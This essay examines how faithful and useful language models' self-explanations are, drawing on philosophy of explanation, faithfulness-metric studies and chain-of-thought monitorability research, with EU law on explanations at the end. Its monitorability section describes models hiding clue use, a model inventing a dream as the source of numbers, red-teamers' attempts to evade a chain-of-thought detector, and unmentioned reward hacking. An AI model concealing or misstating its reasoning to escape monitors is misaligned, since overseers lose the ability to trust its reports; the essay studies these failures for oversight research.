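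The best-known objection to Hempel's claim comes from the philosopher Michael Scriven. Paresis is a brain disease whose only cause is syphilis, but few people with syphilis develop it. If we know only that a patient has syphilis, we should predict that the patient won't get paresis. Scriven argued that if the patient does get it, we can still explain it by the syphilis. Hempel replied that syphilis alone doesn't explain such a rare outcome, just as buying a ticket doesn't explain why someone won the Irish sweepstakes, even though only people with a ticket can win.

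Hempel may be right that the syphilis explanation is inadequate, but it is still true and names a real cause. A failed prediction therefore doesn't prove an explanation false, and the same can happen with language models. Suppose a hint raises the chance that a model answers C from 2% to 20%. In 100 runs with the hint, the model will answer C about 20 times, roughly 18 more than without it. When the model answers C, "The hint led me to C" is very probably true. But a reader who expects C on the next run will be wrong four times out of five.

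Another of Scriven's cases concerns an explanation that omits the strength of a cause. Engineers might blame metal fatigue for a bridge's collapse after ruling out excessive load and external damage. The collapse may be their only evidence that the fatigue was severe enough, in which case they could not have predicted it. Hempel answered that they could have predicted it *if* they had known how severe the fatigue was. This answer defends his thesis but doesn't help a predictor who has only the explanation. Similarly, a model might write that a patient's chest pain counted towards disease and his normal cholesterol counted against it. Without knowing how much each counted, a predictor can't tell how the model's answer will change if both findings change.

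The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes how Hempel extended his account of explanation to statistical laws. If penicillin usually cures a streptococcus infection, taking it can explain a patient's recovery, because recovery was likely. Even a correct explanation of this kind will sometimes predict the wrong outcome, so one failed prediction is weak evidence against it. A run of failures is much stronger evidence.

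### Which changes should an explanation cover?

James Woodward's account of explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003) supports a narrower version of premise 1. Woodward holds that an explanation should let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The syphilis explanation partly meets this requirement. It implies that this patient would not have had paresis without syphilis, although it doesn't let us predict who will get paresis.

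For language models, this suggests testing an explanation by changing the factors it mentions. An experimenter would test the remark about the normal ECG by making the ECG abnormal, and the effect of adding angina would be a separate question. A defender of premise 1 could reply that people want explanations that cover the important changes, whether or not the model mentioned them. That is a good reason to ask for more complete explanations, but it doesn't make the remark about the ECG false.

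David Lewis distinguished such complaints in *Causal Explanation* (1986). He held that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history, and he listed several ways that this information, or how someone gives it, can be unsatisfactory. The table applies some of them to the heart-disease model.

| What is wrong, according to Lewis | In the heart-disease example | Could it lead to a failed prediction? |
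|---|---|---|
| The information is false | "His age decided it" | Yes |
| It is true, but there is very little of it | "I weighed the whole profile" | Yes, because the reader has to guess |
| It is true, but the explainer had no good reason to believe it | The model guesses that angina mattered because doctors usually say so | Not for this edit |
| The reader already knows it | The doctor already expected angina to matter | No, but it doesn't improve the prediction either |
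| The reader wanted to know something else | The model mentions the ECG to a doctor who wants to know about angina | Yes |
| The reader can't take it in | The model buries a correct remark about angina in a long list | Yes |

Four of these six faults can produce the same wrong prediction, but only one of them involves a false statement. The third row shows the opposite problem, because a correct guess gets a perfect score on a prediction test.

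### Backup causes

Even the narrower version of premise 1 has exceptions, because removing a real cause sometimes changes nothing, as when either of two problems was enough to trigger a credit penalty. Suppose a different heart-disease model assesses a patient who has both exercise-induced angina and an abnormal ECG. It answers yes and explains, "The angina decided it." An experimenter then tries all four combinations and gets these probabilities of disease:

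| | Abnormal ECG | Normal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| **Angina** | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| **No angina** | 0.88 | 0.15 |

Removing the angina lowers the probability by only 0.02, so a predictor who trusted the explanation would be wrong. But the explanation could still correctly describe what the model did. The model might check for angina first and use the ECG only when it finds none, so the ECG played no part in the original answer. It might also use both findings every time, in which case the explanation omits an equally strong cause. Both designs produce the same four numbers, so editing these two findings can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires examining the model's internals to see whether the ECG influences the answer when angina is present.

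The same problem affects a finding that Herrewijnen and colleagues cite. Models may still predict whether a text is positive or negative after a researcher removes every word that expresses a sentiment. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that this can be evidence of unfaithfulness if the model's explanation attributed the original prediction to those words. But the words may have caused that prediction, and the model may have guessed from the topic or its general knowledge only after they were removed.

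Changing several factors at once can reveal a backup. In the table, changing the ECG as well as the angina lowers the probability to 0.15. Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier tests for varying one concept at a time, which misses such interactions, and their own comparisons allow two features to differ. But a single comparison then can't show which feature mattered, as in the census example, and testing every combination soon takes many runs, since a record with ten yes-or-no features has 1,023 possible edits.

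Even with a backup, the explanation is unfaithful on the behaviour reading of faithfulness, because readers of "The angina decided it" would expect the wrong answer. It may be faithful on the process reading, so premise 1 is false on that reading.

### Did the predictor draw the right conclusion?

Premise 2 can fail because the predictor is not good at drawing inferences from explanations. Chen and colleagues also measured how well language models agreed with people on these inferences. On factual questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (0.49 and 0.50, where 0 is chance), and GPT-3.5 reached 0.34. On a second task, in which the explained model chose the better of two replies to an online post, people agreed with each other at only 0.27, and GPT-3.5 agreed with them at 0.06. If GPT-3.5 makes a wrong prediction on that task, we learn almost nothing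 about the explanation.

A careful predictor can also go wrong by using a fact that the explained model doesn't use, as with the pigs and chopsticks. Mayne and colleagues take another example from Chen and colleagues, in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The predictor must then guess how the model will answer when asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A dollar bill weighs about 1 gram, so a predictor who knows this will expect a yes. If the model's figure for the bill is 3 grams, it will answer no, which is consistent with its explanation.

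Chen and colleagues fill such gaps with ordinary human knowledge because finding out what the model believes about every new question would take too long. This makes sense for estimating how often readers will be misled, since readers will fill gaps in the same way, but less sense for deciding whether an explanation is unfaithful. Mayne and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping the new case close to the original.

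The predictor may also have to predict something the explanation doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues' annotators could call such a question unsimulatable, but Mayne and colleagues' predictors had to answer yes or no. Requiring an answer is reasonable for an average such as NSG, but any single wrong answer might be a guess unrelated to the explanation, and premise 2 would then be false for that case.

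### Did the test measure the real response?

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so a single answer may not be typical. Suppose a model answers yes to an edited record 60% of the time. A predictor who correctly infers that yes is more likely will still be wrong on 40% of single runs. With 30 runs, most of the answers would be no only about 10% of the time.

Mayne and colleagues estimated how much this matters for two models. They collected many answers to each new question and considered the best possible predictor, which always chooses the model's most common answer. Even this predictor would sometimes be wrong, so its accuracy sets a ceiling on NSG.

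| Explained model | Measured NSG | Ceiling | Share of the ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | 38% |

The two models have almost the same NSG, but Qwen's explanations came closer to the highest score they could have achieved. Random variation accounts for about a third of the gap between Qwen's score and 100%, compared with about a seventh for Gemma. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of the shortfall has other causes. This holds on average, but random variation remains a serious possible cause of any single failed prediction about Qwen until someone repeats the question.

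Trivial changes in wording can also affect the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a missing comma, different spacing or a request for an explanation can change it. This matters most for small effects. In the heart-disease example, making the man 20 years older raised the probability by only 0.02. If writing "a man aged 45" instead of "a 45-year-old man" also changed the probability by 0.02, the increase would not be evidence that age has an effect.

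An edit can also disturb a model just by making the text strange. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that unnatural inputs may lead a model to refuse or to behave in other ways that have nothing to do with the explanation. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how far this problem distorts tests of word highlights. In their illustration, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and the highlighted words are "gorgeous" and "seductive". They keep those words, remove or replace the others, and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

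$$\mathrm{NSR}=\frac{s(\text{kept words})-s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full text})-s(\text{empty})}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for "positive", and an empty text scores 0.50. The calculation is repeated for 50 random sets of words, each the same size as the highlighted set. The win rate is the share of these random sets that the highlighted words beat.

| Treatment of the other words | What the model reads | NSR | Win rate |
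|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | "gorgeous seductive" | 0.79 | 92% |
| Replaced with words from other texts | "gorgeous a seductive an" | 0.39 | 68% |

The same explanation counts as "faithful" in the first row and "weakly faithful" in the second on Basu and Chakraborty's scale. In their main experiments, on seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, the largest gap between deletion and replacement was 44 percentage points. One method's highlights for Llama-3.2 on a sentence-comparison task had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen on the same task, the win rates were 77.3% and 77.5%, and that agreement is much better evidence that the highlights were faithful.

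When words were deleted, the highlights did worse than random words in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and highlighting method. Measuring only the effect of deleting the highlighted words would not have revealed this, because removing almost any words from a short text changes the prediction. In nine of the 18 combinations, the highlights were only slightly worse than random words, with win rates between 45% and 50%.

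The wording of the prompt also mattered. For GPT-2's ratings of film reviews, the win rate of one highlighting method ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five versions of the instructions. These results don't carry over directly to explanations written in sentences, which can state how factors interact or the direction of their effects. But testing such explanations by editing a text requires the same two controls, a second kind of edit and a comparison with random edits.

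Finally, the choice of metric affects what counts as a mismatch. Suppose adding angina had raised the probability of disease from 0.20 to 0.45. Someone who predicted a large rise would be roughly right, but the model's answer would still be no, so a test that recorded only yes or no would count the prediction as a failure.

### Testing the tests

Researchers usually can't check whether a faithfulness test is right, because they don't know which explanations are faithful. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) address this by controlling the reasons for a model's answers. They give one copy of a model the false information that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy that she is a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful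 to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Zaman and Srivastava call the rate at which this happens diagnosticity:

$$D=\frac{(\text{pairs ranked correctly})+\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{ties})}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Random scores would give 0.5. The study tried six tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with four kinds of question. Planting the facts often failed for the analogy questions, so the table leaves out those results, which Zaman and Srivastava call unreliable.

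| Test | Lowest diagnosticity | Highest diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the explanation with dots | 0.585 | 0.893 |
| Cut the explanation short | 0.435 | 0.838 |
| Compare which words matter to the answer and to a post-hoc explanation | 0.438 | 0.658 |
| Add a mistake to the explanation | 0.402 | 0.614 |
| Reword the explanation | 0.385 | 0.556 |
| See whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer | 0.499 | 0.512 |

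Only the dots test beat chance for both models on every kind of question. An earlier version of the paper concluded that all the tests often failed to beat a random baseline, but it had counted ties as failures. When this was changed for the published version, the score of the prediction test in the last row rose from 0.013 to 0.501 for Qwen on the Rihanna type of question. If the underlying results were the same, about 98% of the pairs were ties.

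The large number of ties is unsurprising, because the predictor had to predict the answer to the original question, and both explanations in a pair lead to the same answer. The result is a good reason not to use that version of the test, but it doesn't count against tests that change the question. If someone asked the two copies whether Rihanna is a lawyer, their answers should differ, and the two explanations would lead a reader to expect different answers.

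Zaman and Srivastava also found that tests usually worked better when they measured the change in the answer's probability instead of only whether the answer changed. For the dots test on Qwen, this raised diagnosticity from 0.500 to 0.828 on the Rihanna questions. When the probability is available, a failed prediction about whether the answer changes is therefore weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than a failed prediction about the probability.

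### How strong is the evidence from one failure?

A failed prediction can still be good evidence that an explanation is false, even though it isn't proof. Suppose half of a model's explanations are false. Predictions based on the false ones fail 80% of the time, and predictions based on the true ones fail 30% of the time because of gaps, misreadings and random variation. After one failure, the probability that the explanation is false rises from 50% to 73%:

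$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.3}\approx0.73$$

A second failure raises it to 88% if the two failures are independent. Independence requires a different edit and preferably a different predictor, since the same misreading could spoil both predictions. With a careless predictor, who fails 60% of the time even when the explanation is true, the first failure raises the probability only to 57%. Removing the other sources of failure is therefore the most useful thing an experimenter can do, because true explanations will then fail less often.

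### Checks to make after a failed prediction

The following checks do this in order. Problems with the test come first, because the later checks depend on a sound measurement.

1. **Repeat the measurement.** Run the original and the edited input many times, and include versions with different wording but the same content. If the result that contradicted the prediction disappears, the test was at fault.
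2. **Inspect the edit.** Make sure that it changed only what it was meant to change and that it describes a realistic case. If possible, make the same change in a second way. If the two versions give different results, the test can't settle the matter.
3. **Find out what the explanation implies about the edit.** Give it to several readers who haven't seen the result, and let them reply "nothing". If they disagree with each other, the explanation is ambiguous, and this edit can't show whether it is true.
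4. **If it implies nothing, look for an edit that it does cover.** If there is none, the explanation is empty. If there is one and the model responds as the explanation implies, the explanation is incomplete, as long as the first edit revealed a cause that mattered.
5. **If it implies the wrong result, look for an innocent reason.** Ask the model about any outside facts that the readers relied on, and change other factors together with the one in the explanation to look for backups. If neither accounts for the failure, the explanation is false.

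The first example is the explanation "The absence of angina decided it." Suppose a predictor expects the model to answer yes once the man has angina, but the model answers no. The experimenter then repeats the question 30 times, and the model answers yes 26 times. The first answer was a fluke, so the failed prediction was due to the test and doesn't count against the explanation.

The explanation "I weighed the whole profile" passes the first two checks, because the rise from 0.20 to 0.85 is real and only angina changed. The readers then say that it implies nothing about angina, age, cholesterol or the ECG, so it is empty.

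"The normal ECG counted against disease" also doesn't mention angina, but readers agree that an abnormal ECG should raise the probability. When the experimenter changes the ECG to abnormal, the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.35. The explanation is true but incomplete, because angina has a much larger effect. If some readers took it to mean that the ECG was the main reason, the experimenter should record that separately.

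The readers of "His age decided it" agree that the probability should rise a good deal when the man is 20 years older. It rises by 0.02, no more than it does after a harmless change of wording. Before calling the explanation false, the experimenter has to consider whether the man's youth may have produced the original no, with the absence of angina as a backup that would have produced the same answer if he had been older. That doesn't fit the result of adding angina at age 45, which changed the answer to yes when his youth should have kept it at no. The experimenter could also try ages 25 and 75, in case the model treats 45 and 65 alike. If those edits have no effect either, the explanation is false.

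## Usefulness: what uninformative and unfaithful explanations do to their readers

How useful an explanation is depends on what the reader is trying to do. Someone checking whether a model cheated can learn a lot from reasoning text even when it misdescribes where the answer came from. A patient who reads "I weighed the whole profile" learns nothing about the diagnosis but may trust it more, which can do harm even if the explanation contains nothing false.

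### Catching a model that uses a clue

In hint tests, models often use a clue without acknowledging it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) tested whether an observer could still detect that use just by reading the chain of thought.

METR first had to rule out lucky guesses. Without any clue, Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 52 of 198 hard multiple-choice questions wrong, then got 16 of those 52 right on a second try. If the second try had included a clue, a researcher might have concluded that the model used it without saying so in all 16 cases. METR therefore used maths problems with whole-number answers and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts, so that a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

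The researchers wrote 131 clues. Some stated the answer, and others had to be worked out, such as a line of code that added 4,002 to the length of a sentence. The researchers asked a model to decode each clue immediately, to find out which ones it could use without writing anything down. If it succeeded at most 1% of the time, they classed the clue as requiring written reasoning.

With such clues, only three of 21,272 runs were plausibly unfaithful. The standard was lenient, because a chain of thought passed if it either mentioned the clue or showed the main steps of decoding it. In one of METR's examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, and later adds 7. This chain passes even though it invents a dream as the source of the numbers. A reader can still see that the model isn't solving the maths problem. When a chain had to mention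 the clue to pass, models often failed, even on hard clues.

METR also built a detector from OpenAI's o3, which was given the maths problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of the runs in which the model solved the problem itself. It still caught about 99% of clue use when models could use the clue without written reasoning, although their chains of thought were often unfaithful in those cases. Expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make models hide their clue use. One of their prompts had the model reason like a caveman who takes numbers from the stars. The resulting chains were so strange that the detector still detected that something was wrong.

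These rates probably overstate how well a detector would do in practice, because the two groups of runs used different prompts and problems, and the prompts that made models use clues also left odd traces in the chains. Even at these rates, if one run in 100 used a clue, then in every 10,000 runs the detector would flag about 99 of the 100 that used one and about 376 that didn't, so roughly four in five alarms would be false.

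### Monitorability

Monitorability is how accurately a person or another model can detect a chosen property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning and output. The property might be cheating on a test or being influenced by a patient's sex. A chain of thought can be monitorable without being a true account, as long as it looks different when the property is present.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) rates a model's chain of thought on two qualities. Legibility is how easily a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to produce its output. A chain of thought that states that the model guessed on a multiple-choice question gets full marks for coverage. Neither rating tests whether a monitor would detect anything.

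Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, measured how often chains disclose a particular influence. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B diagnosed thyroid conditions from 22 details about each patient. The researchers removed one detail, such as the patient's sex, and sampled up to 2,000 chains of thought with and without it. Let $p_1$ be the rate of correct diagnoses with the detail and $p_0$ the rate without it. Then

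$$R=\frac{\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)}{p_1},\qquad M=\min\left(1,\frac{\pi}{R}\right)$$

Here $R$ is a minimum estimate of the share of correct diagnoses that the detail influenced, $\pi$ is the share of chains with correct diagnoses that use the detail in their reasoning, and $M$ is the monitorability score. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it. Then at least a fifth of its correct diagnoses depended on the detail, so $R$ is 0.20. If only 2% of those chains use the detail, $\pi$ is 0.02 and $M$ is 0.02/0.20, or 0.1.

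For the real model, patient sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never presented either as a reason, so both scores were close to zero. The model had not decided on these diagnoses in advance and then justified them, because the researchers included only cases where it had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis when it had to answer immediately.

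They also checked whether the detail influenced the answer only at the very end, after the reasoning was written. They took chains written without the detail, stopped each at the point where the model had settled on an answer, and then added the detail to the patient's record. Added this late, the patient's sex had about 7% of its usual effect, and the thyroxine field had 14%. Most of the influence therefore came through the written reasoning, even though the model didn't acknowledge it there.

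This qualifies METR's result. Decoding a hard clue takes a series of steps devoted to the clue, and those steps are visible in the text. A patient's sex can slightly bias many steps without any step mentioning it. METR expects simple influences, such as an applicant's protected characteristics in a review of CVs, to be hard to detect. So even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, the text may not show every influence on that reasoning.

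The score has the same weakness as a count of omitted words, because a model that called all 22 details influential would get a perfect score. Bürger and colleagues also tested only models with up to 31 billion parameters.

Whether a monitor succeeds or fails is weak evidence of whether an explanation is faithful. In one of two experiments in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), three OpenAI models judged whether another model had correctly analysed the security of some code. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the conclusion and a reference answer, but chose the right label for only 42% of one model's analyses. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. Across three models, the judges marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

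In one case the judges missed, a model claimed that a character marking the end of a text would make a program reserve too little memory. This was wrong because the functions that measured and copied the text all stopped at that character. The judges needed to know how the code worked, and they could not have learned that from a faithful report of a mistaken analysis. There was also some evidence that the stated reasoning corresponded to something inside the model. Disabling an internal pattern linked to spotting vulnerabilities changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while disabling random patterns changed 5 to 11.

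In the other experiment, a monitor correctly judged in all 22 cases whether a false expert opinion had changed a model's answer. A simple rule based only on the final answer also got all 22 right, so the chain of thought added nothing.

### Reasons with no content

Calling an explanation "merely uninformative" sounds like mild criticism because an empty explanation can't make a specific false prediction. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tested the effect of empty reasons in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached 120 adults at a university copying machine and asked to go first. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

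| Reason given | Agreed to small favour | Agreed to large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour but had no effect for a large one. Langer and colleagues conclude that people respond to the form of a familiar request until the favour is large enough to make them consider its content. The groups were small, though. For the small favour, 14 of 15 people agreed when given the empty reason, compared with 9 of 15 given no reason, a difference of only five people.

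Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried something similar with a mock diet app. Thirty people chose meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and a third saw real ones. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, but four out of ten people did in each of the other groups. Trust ratings were also generally higher with either kind of explanation.

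With ten people per group, a gap of four to none could easily be due to chance. The empty explanations also had some content. One told users they would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and the four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have been responding to that promise.

Other experiments found the opposite effect. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people judged whether Eurovision songs had won or lost, with advice from an AI. Fewer people followed the advice when the AI gave convincing but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none.

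An empty or bogus explanation doesn't reliably increase trust, but it can still change what people do, in either direction. A test that measures only predictive accuracy would miss this. For example, if every explanation is "I weighed the whole profile", a predictor's accuracy may stay the same while a doctor's confidence in the diagnosis rises.

### Length and confidence

Experiments on explanations written by language models give stronger evidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. In one set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only a statement of about nine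 words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with no reasons, and more confident still in answers with long ones. But the explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference. The long explanations were on topic and seemed full of content, but they were uninformative for this purpose.

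The models had useful information that their ordinary explanations failed to convey. The probabilities they assigned to their own answers separated right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people reading the ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with a low probability. In these cases, people's estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better. The participants' own answers didn't become more accurate, perhaps because most of them didn't know enough to improve on the model's.

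*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested people on answers they couldn't easily check. The participants were high-school graduates, 25 in each of five groups, who saw DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. The rates for wrong answers here are calculated from the reported accuracy.

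| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The chains of thought and the one-sided arguments both made people accept more answers. Most of the increase was in right answers, so people's accuracy rose a little. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by two to five points, which could be chance with only about 100 wrong answers per group. Palod and colleagues call both kinds of text "persuasive but not informative", which is a stronger claim than their figures support. The arguments for and against produced the best balance, raising acceptance of right answers while lowering acceptance of wrong ones.

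People may not discover on their own that an assistant is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got no feedback on their answers were persuaded as much by a model that had been wrong on every earlier question as by one that had always been right. Participants adjusted their trust only when they learned the correct answers. A user who asks about an unfamiliar subject and never learns the correct answer is in the same position as the participants without feedback.

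An explanation can fairly be called "merely uninformative" only if it changes neither the reader's predictions nor their confidence. If it makes a doctor surer of a diagnosis but no better at spotting mistakes, it has done some harm, even if it contains no false statement. The remedy is to say less or to state the uncertainty. Correcting the account of the model's reasons would not help, because this harm is separate from unfaithfulness.

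### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose evaluating self-explanations by their actionability, or how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. A model might translate a technical explanation for someone without training, or supply competing arguments for a group to discuss. In medicine, it could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Researchers would test actionability by comparing people's accuracy, confidence, speed and workload with and without the explanations, and recording how often people wrongly override the model.

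Their position on faithfulness is less clear, because they call actionability a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it", but also want decision-makers to evaluate self-explanations as arguments and not treat them as reports of how the model reasoned. These positions are compatible if we separate claims about the patient from claims about the model. A doctor can check the argument that normal cholesterol lowers the risk of heart disease against medical knowledge, whether or not cholesterol affected the model's answer. But medical knowledge can't confirm "his age decided it", because that is a claim about the model, and a doctor who relies on it needs it to be true.

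The arguments for and against in Palod and colleagues' experiment are an example of the first kind. DeepSeek-V3 wrote them, so they were not a report of how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answers, but they still seem to have helped people judge those answers.

One objection to relying on usefulness is that a false claim may be useful only by luck. Suppose nearly all the older patients at one hospital have exercise-induced angina and almost none of the younger ones do. A doctor who believes that the heart-disease model relies on age will predict its answers well there, although the model relies on angina. The doctor's predictions will be poor at a sports clinic where young patients often have angina.

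Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a general version of this. Take an explanation that can serve as a rule for making predictions, and suppose its average error is currently within $\varepsilon_0$ of the true pattern's. Suppose also that there is a group of cases on which its error is higher than the true pattern's by at least $\delta$. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the current mix of cases is replaced by cases from that group, then

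$$\text{extra error of the explanation}\;\ge\;\lambda\delta-\varepsilon_0$$

In the hospital example, suppose the age rule disagrees with the model on 2% of patients overall but on 90% of young patients with angina. If such patients replace 30% of the hospital's usual mix, the rule will be wrong at least 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.02, or 25%, of the time. Li's theorem is about patterns in data, and "faithfulness" in that paper means fit to those patterns, but the inequality also holds if the true pattern is a model's behaviour.

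The theorem applies to true explanations as well as false ones, since any simplification that is wrong about some group can fail in this way. "The absence of angina decided it" could fail at a clinic where many patients have an abnormal ECG. At the sports clinic, though, this true explanation still works, while the false one fails on exactly the patients for whom age is a poor guide to angina, and it gives readers no reason to check for angina.

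The same objection applies to METR's detector. It works because models currently write out the steps for hard clues in ordinary language, whatever they say about where the numbers came from. METR warns that this could change if training puts pressure on the written reasoning, or if models no longer need to write such steps down. In the small training run from Google's Gemini 4 Argon report, such pressure increased the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention. Anyone who relies on a text that is useful but false has to retest whether it is still useful whenever the model or its training changes.

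### What a person affected by a decision needs

Doctors and monitors see many cases and can learn from their mistakes, but someone refused a loan usually sees only one decision and one explanation. They may want to correct an error in the data, find out what to change before applying again, or challenge the decision as unlawful. To do any of these, they need to know what affected the result.

The EU's Court of Justice considered such a case in C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found the customer's finances inadequate. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The Court held that the explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the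 person's data, in a concise and intelligible form.

Handing over a complex formula doesn't meet this requirement, because an ordinary person can't use it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. A company that regards the information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person can see.

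A statement about how the result would change with different data is a claim about an intervention, like "adding angina would raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.85". Telling a refused customer "I weighed the whole profile" would give them nothing to use. Falsely telling them "Your age decided it" would be worse, because they might give up on correcting the wrong payment record that caused the refusal. The word "actually" in the judgment also rules out giving a plausible reason that played no part.

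A language model's own account is a risky source for such statements. The models that Karvonen and colleagues trained to explain themselves often gave confident but wrong accounts of what would change their behaviour. The company can instead change the data, run the system again several times and report the result. It still has to choose which changes to try, because changing one factor at a time can miss a real cause, as in the credit-denial example.

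Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It covers decisions that organisations base on certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The decision must significantly affect a person, and that person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The heart-disease model would probably fall outside Article 86, because the Act covers most diagnostic software under its separate rules for regulated products such as medical devices.

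The Act's general timetable made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. According to a July 2026 report in The National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus amendment, in force since that month, postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the right may formally apply already, but people may find it hard to use until the duties take effect.

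The organisation has to explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision, even when a person has the final say. If a recruiter rejects an applicant after seeing a low score from a model, even a perfectly faithful account of the score would leave out whether the recruiter read the application and how much the score influenced the decision.
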